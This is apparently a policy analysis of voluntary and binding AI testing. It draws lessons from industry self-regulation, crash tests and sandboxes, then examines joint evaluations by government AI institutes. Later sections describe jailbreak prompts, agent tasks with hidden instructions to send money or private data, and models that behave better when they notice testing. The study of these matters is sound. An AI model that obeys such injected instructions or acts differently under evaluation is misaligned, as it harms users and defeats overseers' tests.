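In the chemical industry, firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members of a voluntary scheme, whereas critics of voluntary AI testing usually expect careful companies to volunteer. King and Lenox suggest that the heavier polluters had more to gain from membership, because after an accident or a lawsuit they could point to it as proof that they had followed accepted practice.

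Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in a model comparing members with non-members, but not in one that controlled for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox therefore caution against claiming that the scheme did harm, and conclude only that they found no sign of a benefit. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, however, non-members improved faster than before and members did not. One possible reason is that the scheme led campaigners to put more pressure on firms outside it.

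The study's weak point is that firms chose whether to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that the first model doesn't correct for this choice. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, the model would make the scheme look worse than it was. The second model relies mainly on the few firms that joined or left during the study.

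In the published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated the effect of membership using factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, a worse result for the scheme than King and Lenox's. Since pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, that is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

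The same two economists found that the scheme worked much better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods found a benefit. Perhaps members worked harder on accidents because explosions make the news and routine emissions usually don't. The industry's reputation did become more resilient. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that accidents at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the scheme began.

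The scheme's managers tried to fix an obvious flaw by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. Certifiers may have little influence if they check whether a company has the right procedures but nobody penalises it for poor results.

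King and Lenox contrast this with the US nuclear industry, whose safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, appears to have been much more successful. The institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says such schemes most need a direct way to penalise firms, followed by clear and impartial checks.

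None of this research measured whether Responsible Care delayed a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. That would be evidence of what the association wanted, but Congress might not have passed a law even without the programme.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the emissions reports that the government already collected from both members and non-members. It also has too few developers to compare the two groups. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in a concentrated industry joins a scheme at about the same time, researchers have nobody to compare the members with. Nobody could therefore prove from company records whether voluntary AI testing is useless or very useful.

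### Euro NCAP: public ratings alongside a law

According to Ward's *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, government-backed researchers developed Europe's crash tests, and legislators voted to require them before the voluntary European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first ratings. This was therefore not a simple case of a voluntary scheme becoming law. Ward's history is detailed but partisan, since Ward leads a sister organisation of Euro NCAP and campaigns for stricter vehicle rules.

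Since the 1970s, European law had required manufacturers to crash cars straight into a solid wall at 50 km/h. Real collisions usually involve only part of a car's front, and the impact can crush the space around the driver. Researchers at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory crashed three popular models in 32 tests to find a more realistic method. They settled on crashing 40% of the car's front into a barrier with a deformable face, at an initial speed of 56 km/h.

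Under pressure from car manufacturers, the European Commission proposed an easier test in December 1994 and postponed the realistic one until after further research. It also lowered the side-impact barrier from 300 to 260 millimetres above the ground, so that the barrier would hit a stiffer part of the car. The Commission admitted that no experimental results supported this change. After a campaign by safety, consumer and motoring groups, the European Parliament, which had recently gained stronger powers to amend legislation, voted unanimously to restore the researchers' tests. The rules applied to new models from October 1998 and to all cars in production from 2003.

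Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, with a similar frontal test at 64 km/h. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so this test involved about 31% more energy than the legal one. The Rover 100, a small car, collapsed completely. Manufacturers said they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass and that a four-star car was impossible, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Volvo produced a four-star car five months later. By Ward's count in 2018, 79% of cars sold in the EU had the top five-star rating.

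The ratings may have helped lead to some later rules. Euro NCAP began testing automatic emergency braking in 2014, and forty countries later agreed to make it standard on new cars, according to *Effects of nine typical technologies for primary autonomous vehicles on road safety*. Supporters of voluntary testing would predict this order of events, but the timing alone can't show that the ratings caused the agreement.

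Public crash-test results gave manufacturers a reason to build safer cars, because buyers could see which cars collapsed and choose others. A private toolkit can't create that incentive. Even with public results, the incentive would be weaker for severe AI risks. A strong frame protects the car buyer's own family, but a business that subscribes to an AI model gains little from the model's refusal to help a stranger make a weapon. Detailed results could also show criminals which model to use.

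Frontier AI also changes too quickly for the schedule used in car testing. Euro NCAP typically updates its test procedures every two years, according to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*. Models also increasingly notice when someone is testing them and could behave better as a result, a problem that crash tests don't have. Still, the European arrangement of a legal minimum with a tougher, more adaptable public test above it isn't specific to cars.

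### The British financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. In it, young financial companies try a new product on a limited number of customers for about six months, while a case officer helps them understand the rules. Between 2016 and 2019, the FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants.

Companies entered the FCA's sandbox in batches, so *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared those already in it with those that would enter later. Entry raised the capital a company obtained over the next two years by 15%, or about $700,000, and increased its probability of raising any capital by 50%. The paper also found that 75% of sandbox companies were still operating, compared with 60% of similar companies that never entered. Some of the difference may reflect the FCA's choice of promising applicants.

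These figures all measure the success of companies. Cornelli and colleagues mention that regulators can use a sandbox to learn about new technology, but they did not test whether the FCA had learnt anything. The FCA's first-year review, *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, concentrates on the time and cost of bringing products to market and draws on feedback from participating firms. Fahy's *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* uses a questionnaire and interviews to study why companies take part. A researcher could measure the regulator's own capacity by examining whether staff found risks sooner after running several batches, or how often a test led the FCA to change a rule, but none of these studies did so.

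The claim that officials learn by doing therefore gets little support from its most famous example. It may still be true, since it would be surprising if case officers learnt nothing from 118 companies. But a government that wants evidence that officials learn from an AI testing scheme will have to collect it deliberately.

The FCA sandbox also operates inside a binding regime. The companies need the regulator's authorisation to do business, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate, whereas frontier developers need no comparable permission.

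### The conditions that separate the cases

| Case | Lever the state already held | Penalty for poor results | Publication | Date for the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | Audits, budgets and contracts | Threat to an agency's IT budget | Agencies reported to other officials | 90 days to report, set in 2017 | Compulsory for agencies, voluntary for most private firms |
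| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | None over most companies | None | No results to publish | None | Draft bill without a sponsor |
| Responsible Care | None within the scheme | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Self-assessments went to the association | Certification from 2005 | More pollution than at comparable plants, fewer accidents |
| European crash tests | Existing vehicle safety law | No approval under the law; bad publicity from the ratings | Yes, by Euro NCAP | 1998 and 2003 | Compulsory tests, then ratings above the legal minimum |
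| FCA sandbox | Authorisation to do business | Loss of access to the market | Names of accepted companies | None needed | More capital for companies; regulator's learning unmeasured |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and some of the conditions occur together. For example, a government that can already keep a product off the market can also set a credible date and penalise failure. But in both cases where a test or framework became compulsory, officials used powers they already had over the people they wanted to bind. In the other cases, good intentions and widespread participation were not enough, and certification without penalties made no measurable difference to chemical plants.

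In the United States, the main obstacle to binding tests for frontier AI is that the government lacks the power to block a release. Contracts give it some influence, but Executive Order 14409 does not authorise a mandatory licence, so Congress would probably have to create that power. European legislators had a similar power over cars decades before they improved the crash test.

The small number of frontier developers could make the other conditions easier to meet. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to provide it even if others contribute nothing. A large developer could support strict tests for everyone if it decided that a catastrophe at a rival would ruin its own business too. The nuclear industry had few companies and did well, but regulation had reduced competition between them. AI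 developers compete intensely, and in a group of five, one refusal leaves a fifth of the developers untested.

Because frontier models change so quickly, legislators need to take some care when setting a date for binding tests in advance. They could fix the date on which developers must submit new models and let a technical body choose the tests shortly before each deadline, rather than naming a benchmark years ahead. Developers would know when the duty began, and officials could use the voluntary period to try out tests and discard the ones that didn't work.

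## Who has used the toolkits and sandboxes?

Officials can use a voluntary period to try out tests only if companies take part. Figures for participation often mix together five different things:

1. Joining a foundation. The AI Verify Foundation counted 200 member organisations in 2025, but a member may never have tested anything.

2. Downloading software. The foundation gave no download figures in its report on its 2025 pilot or in its May 2026 update. They would be hard to interpret anyway, since an engineer can download a program several times and never run it.

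3. Running a test. By May 2026, Singapore's supervised programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Companies that run the software privately don't have to tell anyone, so the full number is unknown.

4. Publishing the result. Participants in Singapore's programme agree to a public case study, which describes the testing but need not include the scores.

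5. Changing a product. A regulator would probably care most about how many companies fixed, delayed or withdrew an application after a test. The foundation gives no such count in either document.

The same gaps affect Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute says that other governments' institutions have adopted it, but a laboratory or private evaluator could use it without telling the institute. Even a full list of users wouldn't show what they test, because Inspect can run anything from a geography quiz to a hacking challenge.

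### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 to learn how people test generative AI applications in real workplaces. By May, 17 deployers (organisations that had built an application or put it to use) were working with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Each application had to be live or intended for live use, and the tester had to be external.

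Most of the applications did office work. Fifteen summarised text, 13 looked up documents before answering and 12 extracted data, and many did more than one of these. Only three used a language model to direct a chain of actions. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for the public. The applications included a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarised medical reports, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, a program at Standard Chartered that drafted emails to wealthy clients, and a recruitment tool that screened candidates.

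The deployers chose which risks to prioritise. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were a priority for 15 of the 17 applications. Harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use were priorities for nine each, bias and damage to reputation for five each, and security and data disclosure for three each. The pairs tested only some of these risks because time was short.

These were sensible choices for these businesses. The recruitment company measured whether its tool favoured candidates of one sex or race, and Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. But a company that chooses which risks to test will mostly pick those that could hurt its customers or its reputation. None of the risk categories in the pilot covered help with weapons or loss of control over a model.

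Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took much of this time, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, although two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred cases can miss failures that add up in heavy use. If an application failed 1% of the time, a hospital using it to summarise 5,000 reports a year would produce about 50 faulty summaries.

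### What the pilot's organisers learnt

Finding realistic test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but someone had to label them before a program could compare answers with them. Ready-made benchmarks were little help here. Testers used them for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check whether a chatbot had correctly read its owner's documents.

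Another lesson was that testers can use one word for different measurements. An answer's "faithfulness" to a document can mean that the document supports everything in the answer, or only that nothing in the document contradicts the answer. An invented but plausible detail would fail the first test and pass the second. An average score can also hide a serious error. A summary of a colonoscopy report could include nine of ten facts and still be useless if the missing fact was the number of polyps.

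Softserve, which tested the hospital's tool, therefore checked the steps in between as well as the final summary. It compared the facts the model had extracted with an expert's list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what recommendation should follow. It used ordinary code for both checks rather than a second language model. Most testers used language models as judges elsewhere, usually after checking them against human experts.

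The Starter Kit gives the wrong figure for how many prompts would catch a rare failure, and the same figure appears in the foundation's report, in an article by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms. The mistake matters little in a voluntary guide, but a regulator would need statisticians to catch such an error before it went into a binding rule.

The foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to join, but it meant that officials learnt how testers work and not how often the applications failed. Officials can use what they learnt to write guidance on methods, but it is not enough to set a pass mark. Participants wanted more standardisation, so that two testers would get the same result for the same system. They also wanted a scheme to accredit testing firms, which Singapore has since announced.

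### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

The pilot became a permanent testing sandbox in July 2025. Testing lasts up to three months, and the AI Verify Foundation accepts an application only if it will add to what the organisers know.

In May 2026 the foundation presented 13 new case studies. Its total of 30 applications probably includes the pilot's 17, since 17 and 13 add up to 30. If so, the permanent scheme had completed only 13 tests in about ten months.

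Some of the new applications were riskier than most of those in the pilot. Changi General Hospital's chatbot answered junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses, MangaChat's offered emotional support to children and young people, and an accounting application used autonomous AI agents. Three organisations from the pilot (the hospital, NCS and Fourtitude) came back for another test, which suggests they found the first one useful. Two testing firms, AIDX and Knovel Engineering, together handled six of the 13 cases.

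### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's pilot was smaller, but NIST collected the results itself and published some of them. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and giving travel advice.

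The tasks stood in for more serious risks. NIST (2025) told its red teamers that a plot spoiler represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. A forbidden ingredient represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and a fictional landmark represented confident false statements. This let NIST test its methods on the public without exposing anyone to real secrets. However, an application that passes the spoiler test might still explain how to make a nerve agent.

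NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, each application answered a fixed list of prompts, with only three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users chatted with it for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Withholding permitted information broke the rules, as did revealing a spoiler, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything.

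Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. In NIST's uncalibrated figures, they judged 185 times that an application had broken a rule and 445 times that it had not. They couldn't decide the other 111 times (15% of these judgements), even though the subjects were as simple as hamburgers and television. Annotators could find it even harder to decide whether a partial answer about a pathogen was dangerous.

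The three levels of testing sometimes gave quite different results. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A regulator who saw only the field test would have thought it much less risky. NIST gave the application an overall score of 6.30, the worst of the three, and the overall scores in the other two published examples also matched their worst results.

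ARIA doesn't certify products, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out. NIST has since written a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations.

### The EU's regulatory sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI regulatory sandbox, in which officials supervise a company while it develops and tests a system. Participation is voluntary. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, and they can use documents from the sandbox to help show that they comply with the act. They must still pay for any harm to third parties.

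EU governments were slow to open sandboxes, which were originally due by 2 August 2026. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had one running, five countries were building one and four had announced plans. In May 2026, still only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That month, European legislators provisionally agreed to give governments another year. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the new deadline of 2 August 2027 is now law.

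These counts depend on what qualifies as a sandbox. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already listed Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes a simulated sandbox, which is useful practice for officials but not the sandbox the act requires.

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, the act's term for AI in uses such as recruitment or healthcare where mistakes can seriously harm people. Marcelin reports that the experience enabled the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the act. The pilot had ended by mid-June 2026, according to El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa* (2026), so the count of one from May may not have held for the rest of the year.

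The guidelines are the best evidence from any of these programmes that officials turned testing into something other companies could use. It is less clear how much the sandbox improved them. One contributor to the CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) objects that sandboxes typically lack a research question, a hypothesis or a method that would give reproducible results. Other contributors want authorities to report failures as well as successes. The act requires annual reports on incidents and lessons learnt, so later sandboxes may provide better evidence.

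Europe's experience suggests that a statute may not create testing capacity quickly. Nearly all member states were late, even though they had two years and the law required only supervised testing of AI systems, which is easier than judging a frontier model. Common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general came only in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Companies also have less reason to hurry, because the rules for many high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027.

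### Why companies join, and why they stay away

Far more sandboxes exist under a looser definition. *AI sandboxes and the private sector*, a 2026 Datasphere Initiative study based on case studies and meetings with people in the field, counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. Some have private hosts, and many aren't part of any plan to enforce a law.

Companies join partly to prepare for regulation, but also to find out whether an AI system works and suits their organisation, to get data, and to try a product in realistic conditions with experts present. These motives fit Singapore's pilot, where the deployers mostly chose to test accuracy.

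Companies stay away from toolkits and sandboxes because they worry about confidentiality, intellectual property and liability, or because reviews take too long and the benefits are uncertain. They also question whether a successful test in one country will count in another. A government can remove many of these worries by keeping results private and letting companies choose the tests, as Singapore does, but it then learns less about the systems.

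### Promises to the White House

From 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing, but the government didn't check whether they did it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red team its models. For every company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators for which it had published enough evidence.

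The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and two apparently met one. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores fit 17%, since they add up to 8 out of a possible 48.

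All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven belonged to a forum that, on the published evidence, shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. They were also the only two to show that their red teaming had covered every risk named in the commitments, including weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour.

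A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require publication. It may also have had good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio although they made no models that produced either. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. But outsiders had no other evidence, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

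### Self-selection

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group probably scored higher because its business practices already matched the commitments more closely, not because it signed earlier. They have no scores from before the companies signed, so they can't tell whether any company changed.

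This problem is called self-selection. When companies decide whether to take part, those that join may differ from the rest in ways that affect the results. Suppose 20 careful companies have applications that fail 1% of the time, and 80 careless ones have applications that fail 10% of the time. If only the careful companies volunteer for testing, officials will see a failure rate of 1%, although the industry average is 8.2%. Testing the same volunteers more would make the 1% figure more precise but no more representative.

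Self-selection can also make a programme look more useful than it is. The Future of Life Institute states that companies that completed testing in the British financial sandbox received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. A more careful comparison by Cornelli and colleagues put the gain in capital at only 15%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but much of the gap probably exists because the regulator admitted promising companies that investors would have liked anyway.

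Heavy polluters joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. A company might likewise join an AI testing scheme to repair a bad reputation, so officials can't adjust the results by assuming that volunteers are safer than average.

In Singapore, the organisers' rules make the sample even more unusual. Participants must be willing to let outsiders test their application and to publish a case study, and the organisers must be able to learn something new from the application. This is a good way to collect varied lessons, but the 30 applications are a poor guide to the typical chatbot in Singapore.

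A government could get better evidence quite cheaply by choosing companies by lottery when a programme has more applicants than places, then comparing those it admitted with those it turned away. This would show whether testing made the applicants' products safer, but not how safe other companies' products were. To learn that, the government would need the power to test companies that hadn't volunteered.

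### How many tested a frontier model for severe risks?

None of the programmes described above in Singapore, Spain or the United States did this. Singapore's pilot and testing sandbox were for applications, and the closest ARIA came to testing for dangerous information was a test involving television spoilers. Spain's 12 systems were "high-risk" because of their intended uses, and the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

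Inspect can run such tests, and governments have run their own under pre-release agreements. The White House commitments covered frontier models and severe risks, but left the companies to run the tests and decide what to publish.

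## Do the tests show what a regulator needs to know?

Officials who test a model under a pre-release agreement can recommend changes but can't impose them, so a wrong result does the developer little harm. Under a binding law, the same result could keep a product off the market. The developer's lawyers would ask whether another laboratory would have got the same score, who decided that an answer was harmful, and how the score relates to real-world danger.

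A test with legal effect therefore has to meet four demands:

1. Repeatability. A second competent team that tests the same model should reach the same verdict.

2. Agreement between graders. Two people, or a person and a model judge (a language model that grades the answers), should mark the same answer the same way.

3. Validity. The score should support the conclusion that the law draws from it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen learns little from its marks in a biology exam.

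4. Resistance to being trained for. A developer shouldn't be able to improve the score by training the model on the test questions.

A voluntary exercise can be weak on all of these except validity. A company that checks its own chatbot wants to compare this month's score with last month's, not with another laboratory's. It can manage with one consistent grader, and it gains nothing by training the chatbot for a test that only its own staff will see. But a test that measures the wrong thing will mislead the company just as it would a regulator. Institutes that only want to compare their methods need even less, because they are looking for disagreement between testers.

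Much of the public evidence on these demands comes from three joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The organisers stressed each time that they cared more about the methods than the scores.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems that each have one correct answer, so grading them takes little judgement. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network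 of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The scores differed because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's output and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they shared code and read each other's transcripts, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The US institute's score was 96.4% and the British one's was 94.8%. If the legal pass mark had been 95%, the model would have failed in Singapore until someone fixed the software. After that, it would have passed in Singapore and the US but narrowly failed in Britain.

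Singapore found its problem because two other institutes had run the same test. An agency working alone and testing each model only once would have no such warning.

On a second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately prompted the same model in different ways. The benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model will invent something. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. The scores differ because the model got different amounts of help, not because any institute made a mistake.

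The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results, because a tester who chooses the settings after seeing the scores can get almost any result. Medical researchers do something similar with drug trials for the same reason.

### Ten languages and a model judge

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second exercise, held in February 2025, which tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Of the 699 English prompts, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. The institutes translated these into nine languages, producing over 6,000 translated prompts, though the Cantonese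 set was only partial.

Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the participating institutes also graded the answers. Where the human and model verdicts differed, the human verdict counted. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

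The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt gave a man's name and address and asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The model recommended legal advice, but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

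Some graders in this exercise may have gone along with the judge's verdicts, which would mean the true rate of disagreement was higher. In the next exercise, the organisers kept those verdicts separate from the graders' worksheets to avoid influencing the graders. Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The annotators in NIST's ARIA pilot couldn't decide 15% of the time, even on television spoilers and meal plans.

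The Cantonese test also had a validity problem. Canadian graders judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired at the start of 2016. A prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation therefore requested something legal. If a regulator borrows another country's test, both a translator and a lawyer have to check the questions.

### How a 5% failure rate could be legal or illegal

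Correcting a score requires knowing which way the judge errs, as well as how often it disagrees with people. A judge that misses harmful answers and a judge that raises false alarms can disagree with people equally often, but the first makes a model look too safe and the second too dangerous.

Suppose a law blocks the release of any model that gives harmful answers to more than 4% of a certain kind of prompt. A tester sends a model 200 such prompts, and the judge marks 10 of the answers, or 5%, as harmful. The model seems to exceed the limit.

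But another 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range in which the underlying rate probably lies:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.05), n is the number of prompts (200) and z is 1.96, which gives an interval that should contain the underlying rate about 95% of the time. The interval is about 2.7% to 9.0%. The legal limit of 4% falls inside it, so the regulator can't be confident that the model exceeded the limit.

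The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose that earlier checks against human graders found that it catches 80% of harmful answers and clears 97% of harmless ones. It then marks 3% of harmless answers as harmful, so:

marked rate = true rate × 0.80 + (1 − true rate) × 0.03

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

The model now seems to be within the limit. Harmless answers are so much more common than harmful ones that even a 3% error rate produces about six false alarms, more than half of the ten marked answers. But if the regulator corrects both ends of the interval in the same way, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7.7%. That range includes the 4% limit, so the test doesn't clearly show whether the model meets it.

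Testing more prompts would help less than one might expect. Suppose the tester sends 2,000 prompts and the judge flags 100 answers. Without the correction, the interval is about 4.1% to 6.0%, a clear breach. With the correction, it is about 1.5% to 3.95%, a very narrow pass. The verdict would depend on whether the law required the regulator to correct for the judge's errors.

The corrected rate also depends heavily on the regulator's estimate of how often the judge clears harmless answers. In the original example, the corrected rate is 5.1% if the judge clears 99% of them and zero if it clears 95%. A check on 200 harmless answers that found six false alarms would give an estimate of 97%, with an interval of about 94% to 99%. People would need to grade a great many answers to narrow that interval, separately in every language.

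A legislature can't remove this uncertainty, but it can decide who has the burden of proof. The model in the original example stays off the market if the developer has to show that its rate is below 4%, but the company can release it if the regulator has to show that the rate is above 4%.

### Agents and the limits of pass or fail

The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data elsewhere. A third group was innocent but risky, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

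Agents did much worse than chatbots had. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, averaging 46%. The other's ranged from about 14% to 35%, averaging 23%. Together the two models passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages, but this advantage came from only one of them. Each model did each task once, so a pass rate of 46% in one language has a 95% interval of about 38% to 54%, and small differences between languages could be due to chance.

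A low pass rate didn't necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't get its tools to work in an innocent but risky one. About 30% of innocent tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Some passes were also misleading, because the agent had copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction. A more capable version might recognise the instruction and obey it. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that frequent technical failures made it hard to assess how the agents would behave as they became more capable.

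The model judges also often disagreed with people. Each of the two judges graded every task, and they differed from people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, but a judge sometimes passed it for not finishing. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a regulator couldn't use the same correction for every language.

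### Why weak elicitation understates ability

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, matters most in tests for severe risks. If a tester gets a model to break into a protected computer, the test has shown that the model can do it. But weak elicitation can only understate what a model can do, so it can let a dangerous model through. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on SQuAD2.0, only the US institute would have found that Llama needed them.

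In the cyber part of the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office measured how much test settings affect the results. They gave two open models 119 capture-the-flag challenges from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each challenge. On Intercode, the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results across its ten attempts on 45 of 79 challenges, and the other did on 39. Counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds would therefore produce very different scores from allowing only one attempt. The ten-attempt rule is usually more sensible for severe risks.

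Other settings mattered less. Removing individual tools or changing the prompt had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could process and produce led to almost no extra successes. UK AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models, and advises testers to find the point at which raising the limit stops helping and set it above that point. A law could require developers to submit evidence that they had done so.

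Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but it is Model F in the British summary. An error like this does little harm in a research exercise, but in a regulator's ruling it could block the wrong company's product.

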